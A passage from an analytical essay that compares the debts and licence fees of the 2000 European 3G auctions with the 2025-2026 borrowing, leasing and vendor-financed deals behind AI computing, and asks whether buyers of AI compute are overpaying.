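France Telecom lost €20.7 billion in the same year. Converge Digest's *France Telecom Reports 21 Billion Loss* lists €7.3 billion for MobilCom as the largest item. MobilCom was a German company, part-owned by France Telecom, that had won a 3G licence in 2000. The next largest item was €4.4 billion for Equant, which ran data networks for businesses and had nothing to do with 3G.

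### The lenders' position

The Bank of England warned banks about telecom lending in December 2000, after the British and German auctions. Central Banking's *BoE warns on telecoms debt* reports the Bank's concern that the companies needed a lot of finance while the returns were "some way in the future". Later that month the rating agency Moody's called the loans a credit concern for European banks, but did not expect them to cause a banking crisis, according to Investment Executive's *Telecom loans by European banks cause for concern*.

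Moody's was right about the banks. The CFO's *Banks unconcerned by defaults* (2002) explains that banks had split the large loans among themselves, and quotes an analyst at the rating agency Fitch who thought they could absorb the losses. The big European operators also had profitable businesses. BT's EBITDA was £6.5 billion in the year its debt tripled, about the same as the year before. The operators kept paying their lenders, and their shareholders bore most of the loss.

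### Late networks and easier terms

Strained companies tried to spend less on 3G. Gruber reports that several put off building their networks despite their licence commitments. Some in Norway handed their licences back and gave up the fees they had paid. Others began building networks jointly with rivals. The German chancellor encouraged this in March 2002, while the European Commission worried that sharing equipment would make it easier for companies to collude.

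Governments also eased the licence terms. After looking at the British and German auctions, the French government set a fee of about €55 per inhabitant for each country-wide round of licences, without holding an auction. Only two companies applied for the four licences, and the government then cut the fee to €21. Italy extended its licences from 15 years to 20. Mackley describes regulators in several countries who lowered the share of the population that a network had to reach, or allowed more time to reach it. Companies that did build networks cited their debts when they asked for looser regulation.

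By 2002, when many analysts thought the licences were worth little, regulators' strongest threat, taking a licence away, had lost much of its force. A regulator who revoked one would have had idle frequencies, one fewer competitor and perhaps no buyer. Mackley models the negotiations as bargaining in which each side's share depends on what it would have if the talks failed. On that view, the debts helped companies negotiate, because a regulator who insisted on the original terms risked ending up with no network.

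High fees cannot explain all of this, because Norway charged only about €32 per inhabitant. France Telecom was among the winners in Sweden, where the licences were almost free, but when it published its 2002 accounts it was planning to reduce its presence there or leave. These companies could have given up because 3G looked unprofitable even without a fee, or because they had run short of money after paying for licences and takeovers elsewhere.

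### Whether a fee already paid should matter

Binmore and Klemperer apply the reasoning from their refund example to investment as well as prices. A phone company will build any mast that earns more than it costs, whatever the company paid for its licence.

Binmore and Klemperer conceded that this could fail if lenders won't finance good projects. A company that has spent its cash on a licence must raise money for its next investment from outsiders, who may charge it more. They doubted that this stopped many profitable investments. By the summer of 2001 at least four of the five British winners, including the newcomer, had arranged the money for their networks. They added that selling licences cheaply would amount to a subsidy, and that those who favour it should explain why phone companies deserve a subsidy more than other industries.

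The licence fee was a sunk cost, but the companies still owed the loans that had paid for it. Mackley uses option theory, which puts a value on being able to wait, to show how a higher cost of borrowing can delay the building of a network. Suppose a network costs £100 million and will bring in either £16 million or £8 million a year for ever, with equal chances, and the company will learn which within a year. If investors require a return of 8 percent, building now is worth £50 million on average and waiting is worth £46 million, so the company builds. At 9 percent, building now is worth £33 million and waiting £36 million, so it waits.

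The downgrades raised France Telecom's yearly interest by the equivalent of about 0.4 of a percentage point on its whole debt. This was less than in the example, though the rate on new loans probably rose by more. Any effect of higher interest on investment is also hard to see in the figures. Deutsche Telekom cut its spending on equipment and other long-lived assets by €3.3 billion in 2002, to €7.6 billion, but BT planned to spend almost as much in the year after its crisis as in the year before. Even a company with no debt would have built less in 2002 if it expected fewer 3G customers.

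Binmore and Klemperer also acknowledged that prices could rise indirectly. Poorer companies may be more willing to risk colluding illegally, especially if they could not afford the fine anyway. Binmore and Klemperer were more worried that regulators would accept the argument that companies deserved to recover their fees. The British regulator, Oftel, was then considering whether operators could charge other phone companies more for connecting calls to the operators' customers, and the operators wanted the auction fees counted as a cost.

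Later studies disagree on whether spectrum costs affect what customers pay. Sims reports in *Do spectrum costs have any effect on consumer prices?* that the consultancy NERA found a "significant correlation" between cheaper spectrum and cheaper mobile data in richer countries. NERA did the work for the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, whose members benefit from cheap spectrum. Two academics, Cambini and Garelli, published at about the same time and found no link.

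A correlation between licence fees and prices would not show that fees raise prices. If customers in one country are willing to pay more for data, companies there will bid more for licences and also charge more. Sims raises a better objection to the standard view that the fees don't affect prices. One landlord who overpaid for a house cannot raise the rent above the going rate, but it may be different if every landlord in town overpaid. For phone companies to do the same, they would all have to hold prices up together, which is the collusion that Gruber's model predicts when fees are too high.

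### Two American comparisons

In the United States, a licence debt had already delayed a network for years. NextWave, the largest winner of the 1996 C block auction, filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences for non-payment and sold them again in January 2001 for roughly $16 billion, more than three times NextWave's original bid. NextWave sued, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt company's licences merely because the company had failed to pay. NextWave then sold most of its frequencies to established operators. The frequencies had gone largely unused for about eight years, and NextWave made money from the delay.

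The European winners had paid in full, so they could not hold on to unpaid licences in this way. Binmore and Klemperer had argued against letting companies pay from future revenue, partly because of the American defaults.

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, which involved no auction, also hurt telecom companies. Telephone companies and start-ups laid cable across the United States and under the oceans, many of them relying on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Several companies built along the same routes, and the price of carrying data collapsed. Concert, BT's joint venture with the American company AT&T, earned BT £69 million in the first quarter of 2000 and lost it £89 million a year later, partly because international traffic had become so cheap to carry.

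Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. WorldCom had also fraudulently hidden billions of dollars of costs, so overbuilding wasn't the only cause of its collapse.

The fibre companies had misjudged demand and raced one another to meet it, and they could not blame a government for the price they paid. Their cables, unlike AI chips, stayed usable for decades, so later owners could use the spare capacity as traffic grew.

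### Who lost and who bought cheaply

People who held telecom shares in 2000 lost the most, while the treasuries that sold the licences kept the money. Investors who bought after the crash often did well. The Singaporean company ST Telemedia acquired more than 60 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million. In 2006, Telefónica of Spain paid £17.7 billion for O2, formerly mmO2. That was more than twice the company's value when BT spun it off in late 2001, and investors who bought shares at that time got the licences for much less than BT had paid.

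The operators mostly recovered. BT had cut its net debt to £8.4 billion by March 2004, slightly less than before the auction. France Telecom's *2003 Annual report* shows a profit of €3.2 billion, a year after its record loss. Deutsche Telekom kept T-Mobile USA, the purchase behind most of its 2002 write-downs, and the US business has since become the group's most valuable.

3G itself took much longer to become profitable. Hutchison, the newcomer that won the largest British licence, opened the country's first 3G network in March 2003, but many customers had little use for mobile data until smartphones spread later in the decade. Its 3G businesses around the world did not make a combined full-year operating profit until 2010, almost halfway through the British licence's term.

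## How much is being spent on AI computing and who is lending

The telecom companies bought most of their licences within a year, largely on credit. The biggest buyers of AI computing have been making purchases for several years and paid for the early ones with their own cash, but they now spend so much that they are borrowing too.

The table gives their capital expenditure in billions of dollars, rounded. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by Fitzgerald. The 2026 figures are the plans the companies gave investors in October, as Fitzgerald lists them.

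| Company | 2024 | 2025 | July to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 51 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | over 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135 to 145 |
| All four | 251 | 416 | over 210 | 720 to 740 |

The four companies' plans add up to about 75 percent more than they spent in 2025. In January they had planned to spend about $640 billion. Only Microsoft has since cut its plan, by $5 billion, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

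Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, robots and satellites, and only $96.5 billion of its 2025 spending went to its cloud business. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expects the largest hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers to roughly double to $380 billion in 2026, partly because memory chips have become more expensive. However, the table leaves out Oracle, which expects to spend about $70 billion in its current financial year, and most of the data centres that the four companies rent from others.

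### Forecasts up to 2030

Forecasters have kept guessing too low. In December 2025, analysts at Bank of America expected the hyperscalers' capex to reach $632 billion by 2029, according to Fortune (2025). Four companies now plan to spend more than that in 2026. The rating agency S&P raised its forecast almost as fast:

| Forecaster | When | Companies covered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | December 2025 | Largest hyperscalers | $632 billion in 2029 |
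| S&P | Spring 2026 | Five | $750 billion in 2026, $1 trillion by 2029 |
| Moody's | July 2026 | Largest hyperscalers | $785 billion in 2026, nearly $1 trillion in 2027 |
| FactSet | July 2026 | Five | Over $900 billion by 2028 |
| S&P | August 2026 | Six | Over $1.3 trillion by 2027 |

FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* gives the spring forecast, and Benzinga (2026) reports the one from Moody's. The August forecast, in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), is higher partly because it adds SpaceX, the rocket company, which now also leases out data-centre capacity. S&P also expects the six companies to spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030, according to Reuters (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). That would average about $1.2 trillion a year, nearly three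 times what the four largest spent in 2025.

These forecasts are weak evidence about demand. FactSet notes that analysts' estimates are close to the companies' own plans, so analysts raise their estimates when the companies raise their plans. S&P also generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028.

### When the cash stopped covering the bill

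In 2025 the four companies generated $580 billion in cash from their operations, more than $160 billion above their capital spending. Their planned capital spending for 2026 exceeds that $580 billion by about $150 billion, so they can cover it with cash from operations only if their businesses grow very quickly.

Amazon's operating cash flow no longer covers its capital spending. In the year to September 2026, operating cash flow rose 29 percent to $168.3 billion, but free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

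The same results included the highest operating margin in Amazon's history. A company can have negative free cash flow and high profits at the same time because accountants spread the cost of a machine over its life. If a company buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, its cash falls by $60 billion immediately, but its profits fall by only $10 billion a year. Most of the cost of the 2026 purchases has therefore yet to be deducted from profits.

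Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared operating cash flow and capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. From the spring of 2023 to early 2026, operating cash flow grew about 23 percent a year and capex about 70 percent. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined capex would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex already exceeded its operating cash flow, and the same would happen at Alphabet in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028.

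Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, though one quarter can mislead. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion partly reflected a European Commission fine and a large purchase of inventory for chip systems that it plans to sell. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the year to September, down from $209 billion.

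S&P is more pessimistic, expecting all six companies on its list to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. They would have to spend their savings, sell shares or borrow.

### Bonds and new shares

The most visible way to borrow is to sell bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that adding chipmakers and data-centre operators would bring the total above what some large countries, including Britain, borrow. The Bank thinks AI companies may be pushing up interest rates for other borrowers.

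According to FactSet, new debt equalled 9 percent of capex at the five hyperscalers in their 2024 financial years and 32 percent in the year to mid-2026. Their total debt is now about $700 billion. Investors are still buying the bonds, but demand has weakened. Amazon's $25 billion sale in the summer drew orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March.

Selling shares is safer for the company than borrowing, because it never has to repay shareholders. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion this way in June 2026, the largest share sale ever by a listed company. About half of the money is for AI and other general spending, and most of the rest covers taxes on employees' share awards.

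### Leases and separate companies

Renting a data centre lets a company avoid paying for it up front. If it signs a 15-year lease on a building that will open in 2028, it is committed to paying the rent, but the debt does not appear on its balance sheet until the lease begins. FactSet puts the five hyperscalers' commitments of this kind at about $820 billion, more than all their existing debt. Alphabet, which borrowed little until recently, had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not started by September. It had also committed to buying $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate.

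Moody's warns about reported lease commitments in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Accounting rules require companies to make predictions, such as whether they will renew a lease, and a company that predicts it won't can report a smaller commitment.

Meta's data centre in Louisiana shows how much room there is for judgement in counting a company's debt. A special-purpose company set up to own the project is building it. Meta holds 20 percent of that company and outside investors hold the rest. Meta has agreed to rent the data centre and to guarantee the investors' returns if it does not renew the lease. It has a similar arrangement in Texas, and the two projects together should cost $41 billion, with Meta contributing about $8 billion. Meta's balance sheet therefore shows only a fraction of the debt, although Meta would bear much of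 the loss if it no longer needed the buildings.

A technology analyst at a large bank told IFR, a bond market magazine, that the hyperscalers bring in outside money because their free cash flow has turned negative. Much of this money is private credit, meaning that investment funds lend directly to a company instead of buying its bonds on the open market. The funds invest money from insurers and other institutions that want steady payments for years, such as rent from a long lease to a large technology company.

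### One deal from lender to lab

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing in the United States, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans behind that plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings.

The chips are TPUs, which Google designs with help from the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic wanted enough of them to use more than a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It agreed to lease them for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company created to own them. AI XPV Platform buys racks of the chips with loans from a group led by funds managed by Apollo, a large private credit firm. The group also includes Blackstone and several global banks. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. The lenders provide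 the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so nearly all of what they have lent is always backed by machines they could seize.

They committed $34.5 billion on three sets of terms:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
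| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when AI XPV Platform still owed $24 billion to the A lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange to sell the racks. If the racks sold for $10 billion, the A lenders would get all of it, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $14 billion, and the B lenders would lose their $4 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is reportedly $29 billion.

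Broadcom's actual loss would depend on why Anthropic had failed. If Anthropic had lost its customers to OpenAI, other labs would want the racks, and Broadcom might lose very little. If demand for AI had collapsed, the racks would sell for little, and Broadcom would owe the most just as its own sales were falling.

Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic money. If the A2 lenders had demanded the same 8.5 percent as the B lenders, interest on that part of the loan would cost up to $660 million more a year. Epoch AI points out that this figure overstates the guarantee's value, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

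The buildings are financed in the same way, but by different companies. Developers at five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres. Fluidstack, a company that runs AI data centres, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The lease there runs for ten years, twice as long as the lease on the chips, so Fluidstack could still owe rent on the building after Anthropic has returned the machines inside it.

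The lenders and Broadcom can all take part without being certain that Anthropic will succeed. The A lenders rely mostly on Broadcom, Broadcom makes money from selling the hardware, and the B lenders earn extra interest for taking more risk. But all the loans depend on revenue from Anthropic's customers, and if those customers don't pay enough, the lenders and Broadcom each have to rely on someone else's promise.

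### Suppliers who pay their customers

Economists call it vendor-supported financing when a supplier guarantees its customer's debts. The financing is circular when the supplier's money goes to the customer and then returns to the supplier. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no one outside the two companies has yet paid for anything.

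A supplier may have good reasons to help finance its customers. Broadcom and Google understand TPUs better than an insurance company does, and can more easily find another use for them. But circular deals can mislead investors by making demand seem stronger than it is. Amazon's profits for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of gains on its investment in Anthropic, which also rents computing from Amazon.

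*Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) lists some of the forms S&P found, including guarantees of a machine's value at the end of its lease and "take-or-pay" contracts, such as most frontier labs' compute commitments. The labs have little collateral, so other companies borrow to build the compute, relying on the labs' promise to pay for it.

Bao's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, a Chinese-language article about the same S&P report, quotes S&P's warning that a default by one party would hurt those who had lent to it, guaranteed its assets or were waiting for it to pay them. Each arrangement may be manageable for one company, but a sharp fall in demand would test them all at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" for similar reasons.

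### What the $4 trillion adds together

The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This includes debt they have already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, which are promises to lend or pay if another source of money fails (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The estimate covers the same six companies that S&P follows (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

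The parts carry very different risks. A company has to repay a bond whatever happens. A purchase commitment also takes cash, but the company gets chips or electricity in exchange, and might renegotiate with a supplier that wants to keep its business. A guarantee costs nothing unless someone else defaults. For example, if the total includes Google's backing for Fluidstack's rent, it includes money that Google will probably never pay.

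Adding the Bank's $4 trillion to S&P's $7 trillion of expected capex would also not give the full cost of the build-out, because it would count some spending twice. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone would make up almost a quarter of the Bank's total, and much of that sum will become capex as suppliers deliver the equipment.

In other ways the figure is too small. It covers only the hyperscalers, so it leaves out what the frontier labs owe, what smaller data-centre companies have borrowed and what Broadcom has guaranteed. Some of the hyperscalers' own promises may also be missing. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, told reporters in October that it was "safe to assume" there was more debt that S&P could not see.

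The $4 trillion is therefore best read as the total of commitments that depend, directly or indirectly, on AI revenue. It is about seven times the operating cash the four largest companies earned in 2025.

### Will lenders run out of patience?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's lenders had committed much of the money early in the year, before its revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May, and some did so without Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say the chip deal is the first in a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute for frontier labs by 2028.

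The case is persuasive for large labs with fast-growing sales. But it is a single case, and the lender carrying the least risk needed a very strong company behind the loan. Later deals would need similar support. If Broadcom guaranteed debt at the same rate for all 20 gigawatts, its guarantees would total roughly $600 billion, although the amount at risk would shrink as the labs paid their rent.

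Credit investors have also become more nervous since August. Jones reported in October that debt from AI infrastructure companies had fallen to increasingly stressed prices. Faisal writes that in November banks including Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to pass some of their AI loans to other investors, and that some private credit funds were becoming choosier. SpaceX still arranged $32 billion of debt that month to pay for access to chips.

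Lenders are still lending, but they distinguish more sharply between borrowers. If that continues, a lack of financing will hold back weaker data-centre companies first, while Alphabet or Microsoft could keep building. A lab's growth would then depend more on whether a company of that size would back it financially.

### How the debts compare with those of 2000

The ratio that France Telecom's banks watched, debt divided by yearly EBITDA, also suits this comparison. BT's ratio went from about 1.3 to 4.3 in the year it bought its 3G licences. The table sets the telecom ratios beside those of the hyperscalers:

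| Borrower | Date | Debt divided by EBITDA | What counts as debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | March 2000 | 1.3 | Borrowing minus cash |
| BT | March 2001 | 4.3 | Borrowing minus cash |
| France Telecom | End of 2002 | 4.6 | Borrowing minus cash |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Mid-2026 | About 1 or less each | All borrowing |
| Oracle | Forecast for the year to May 2027 | About 4.5 | S&P's adjusted debt |

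The four largest hyperscalers have about as much debt relative to earnings as BT had before the auction, and subtracting their cash from that debt would make them look even safer. A company whose debt equals one year of earnings would have to borrow more than another three years' worth of earnings to reach BT's peak.

The hyperscalers also borrow a smaller share of what they spend than BT did. Their new debt covered about a third of their capex, while BT borrowed the whole cost of its licences and takeovers, which was almost three times its EBITDA in a single year. Amazon, the most stretched of the four, spent about $1.25 on property and equipment for each dollar of operating cash it earned in the year to September 2026.

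Counting the $820 billion of future leases as debt would more than double the five hyperscalers' total and narrow the gap with the telecom companies. But the telecom ratios also leave out those companies' commitments to build networks, so adding leases only for the hyperscalers would make the comparison unfair.

The bigger difference is that hyperscalers must replace their computing equipment every few years to keep competing. FactSet estimates that this equipment accounts for 60 percent of their 2026 capex, up from 43 percent in 2022. A telecom company paid for its licence once and could use it for about 20 years, which let BT cut its spending and sell assets until its debts were manageable. The hyperscalers are starting from a much safer level of debt than BT reached, but their spending is still rising and they expect it to rise again in 2027.

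### Strong and fragile borrowers

S&P rates Alphabet AA+, one step below the top, and gives it more room than any of the others to borrow or to earn less than expected before a downgrade. Microsoft has the top rating and would be the last to run short of cash if the trends Epoch AI describes continued. But S&P holds it to a stricter limit, and its rating would come under threat if its debts and similar commitments reached about one year of EBITDA.

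Amazon's credit is solid, but it has less room before a downgrade. As Nangle reads S&P's projections, Amazon would lose its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings improved or its capex slowed. FactSet thinks downgrades of the four largest companies are unlikely in the near future. They disagree mostly because FactSet looks at ordinary debt, while S&P also counts leases and other commitments. Even after a downgrade, Amazon would have a better rating than most companies.

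S&P wrote that none of the six companies quantifies its returns on AI, so in these ratings it generally assumes that the investment will pay off. A high rating is therefore not independent evidence that the spending is sound.

Oracle is the weakest of the large borrowers. In July S&P cut its rating to BBB−, one step above junk and the level to which it cut France Telecom in 2002. PPC Land reports that S&P expects Oracle to spend nearly $42 billion more than its operating cash flow in the year to May 2027, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion. S&P would consider another cut if Oracle's adjusted debt passed 4.5 times EBITDA, which is about where it expects the ratio to be. Another cut would make Oracle's bonds junk, and many funds that can't hold junk would have to sell them. Oracle has about $117 billion of dollar bonds in the main indexes.

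Oracle also depends heavily on one customer, because much of its borrowing and leasing is to build capacity for OpenAI. It has signed leases of 15 to 19 years whose total cost is almost three times its planned capex for the year. If OpenAI paid late or asked for less capacity, Oracle would still owe the rent. Unlike France Telecom, Oracle has no government behind it.

The most fragile borrowers are the neoclouds, smaller companies that buy AI chips with borrowed money and rent them out. CoreWeave, which Nvidia backs, is the best known. In November its bonds due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a price that would return buyers about 18 percent a year if CoreWeave paid in full.

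That price makes it much harder for a neocloud to compete. The data centre in the earlier example costs $60 billion, lasts six years and costs $5 billion a year to run. An owner that borrowed the whole sum at 5.75 percent, the rate on the A2 part of the Anthropic deal, would need about $18.5 billion of revenue a year. At 18 percent, it would need almost $26 billion, about 40 percent more.

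## Are the buyers of AI computing overpaying?

Each 3G winner paid for its licence once, at a public price, whereas buyers of AI computing sign hundreds of contracts on different terms. Outsiders also rarely learn what a particular machine earns. The most practical definition of overpaying is failing the payback test. To blame a failure on the winner's curse rather than bad luck, we would also need to find that the companies with the highest forecasts bought the most and then did worst.

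Few companies publish forecasts that anyone can check later, but Anthropic comes close. At the end of 2025, Amodei thought its 2026 revenue might be between $20 billion and $50 billion. Revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Even if sales stop growing, the year will end at about $50 billion, the top of the range. The winner's curse predicts the opposite, that revenue will fall short of forecasts, but this is one company in one very good year, and its largest compute bills are still to come.

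### Revenue

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Huamani, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026), after growing 82 percent in the second quarter (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 percent, and Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 percent.

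Part of Google's jump in cloud sales may not repeat. Google has begun selling complete systems built around its TPU chips, and *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth. Google earns revenue from these systems once, when it sells them, rather than over years of renting them out.

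The payback test gives a rough idea of whether this growth is enough. In the earlier example, a data centre that cost $60 billion needed $21 billion of revenue a year, or 35 percent of its cost. The table applies that percentage to Alphabet's capex. The 2027 figure comes from Gerut (2026), *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*; Alphabet has said only that its spending will "increase significantly".

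| Year | Alphabet's capex | Yearly revenue needed to pay it back |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $91 billion | $32 billion |
| 2026 | About $200 billion | $70 billion |
| 2027 | About $300 billion | $105 billion |

Google Cloud now sells about $62 billion a year more than it did a year ago, roughly double what the 2025 spending required. Spending from all three years requires $207 billion, which the cloud business will reach in early 2029 if it keeps adding $62 billion a year. Alphabet therefore passes the test for what it has already built, but it needs two more years of similar growth to pass for the rest. The test is harsh in one respect, because Alphabet also uses some of these machines for its search engine and its own AI models, which bring in money outside the cloud business.

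The labs' revenue is harder to compare. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $50 billion a year, while investors had been circulating a figure of about $70 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026), a newsletter on company filings, explains that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable.

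Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 100 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this "not good growth" and attributes the slowdown mainly to rivals' models having caught up for a while. At 47 percent every quarter, revenue would grow a little under fivefold in a year, close to the disappointing case Amodei warned about in February.

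Anthropic's compute bill grew about 77 percent in the quarter to $9.86 billion, rising from about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue to 58 cents, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The company owes another $69.8 billion on its commitments over the following 12 months. To keep compute at 58 cents on the dollar, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in that time, which means growing about 24 percent a quarter. That is half its latest pace, so growth could slow by that much without compute taking a larger share of revenue.

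### Backlogs and the customers behind them

A backlog is revenue that customers have contractually promised but the seller has not yet earned. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), and CoreWeave's was $132.5 billion (Sean, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*, 2026).

Backlogs are better evidence of demand than sales forecasts because customers have signed contracts. But a backlog is only as reliable as the customers in it, and a few labs account for much of the total. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, about 19 percent of Amazon's backlog. OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon, so if it has used little of that so far, the two labs make up over a third of the backlog. Anthropic has also promised Google at least $121.3 billion, which would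 be about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog if Alphabet counts the full amount.

The neoclouds depend on single customers too. One customer provided 30 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter, and another provided 33 percent at Nebius, a rival, according to Sean's *Customer Concentration, Explained* (2026). The companies' filings do not name these customers. CoreWeave's bonds trade far below face value despite its huge backlog of customer commitments, so bond investors evidently doubt whether the company can turn those commitments into enough cash.

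Anthropic's contracts are hard to get out of. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Its contract with Microsoft, for at least $44.9 billion, lets Anthropic cancel only capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver, unless Microsoft breaks the agreement. Altogether Anthropic has signed for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure, about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. However, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of these commitments as conditional or as ones that one side can end.

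Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised cloud companies. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June its customers' firm commitments totaled about $10.8 billion. So a cloud company's backlog replaces the risk that thousands of businesses will use less AI with the risk that one lab will be unable to pay, which itself depends on how much AI those businesses use.

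Alphabet is exposed to AI demand both through what the labs owe it directly and through the $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises it has given for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Its backlog also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. If AI demand fell sharply, Alphabet could lose customers and have to pay other companies' rent in the same year.

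### Rents, idle machines and ageing chips

Empty data centres would be the clearest sign of overbuilding, but cloud companies rarely publish how much their AI chips are used. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who has a strong incentive to reassure investors, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum reports.

The prices buyers pay are more convincing evidence that compute is scarce. Anthropic had run out of long-term capacity, so in the third quarter it spent about $5 billion on more expensive short-term compute, equal to about half its compute bill for the quarter. A company about to go public would not pay extra for machines if cheaper ones were available.

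A high price for short-term capacity is also not necessarily a mistake, because the buyer gets the right to stop. Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Together they are worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. A lab unsure of next year's revenue may sensibly pay more per hour for a contract like that than for one that binds it until 2036.

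Shortages end, though, and rents can then fall fast. During the 2023 shortage, some suppliers charged about $8 an hour to rent Nvidia's H100 chip, and by late 2024 some were asking about $2. The data centre that cost $60 billion has to earn an average of $21 billion a year over six years. If rents fall by a fifth every year, it has to earn about $34 billion in its first year to average that much. A buyer who calculates the return as if today's rents will last will overpay even if every machine stays busy.

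The accounts do not show how long a chip remains useful. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, and Anthropic has leased its TPUs for five. Old chips keep earning money while customers cannot get enough new ones, so the six-year assumption looks safe during a shortage but will not really be tested until supply catches up.

AI models seem to lose their value faster than the chips do. Anthropic's slower third quarter suggests that a lab can lose ground within months when a rival releases something better. By Kahn's figures, most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to research on future models, and much less went to serving customers. The money spent on training a model is gone once customers move on, but the chips can train the next one. Much of the labs' demand for computing comes from their race to build the next model, so the claim that "demand exceeds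 supply" reflects that race as well as demand from customers.

### How shares reacted

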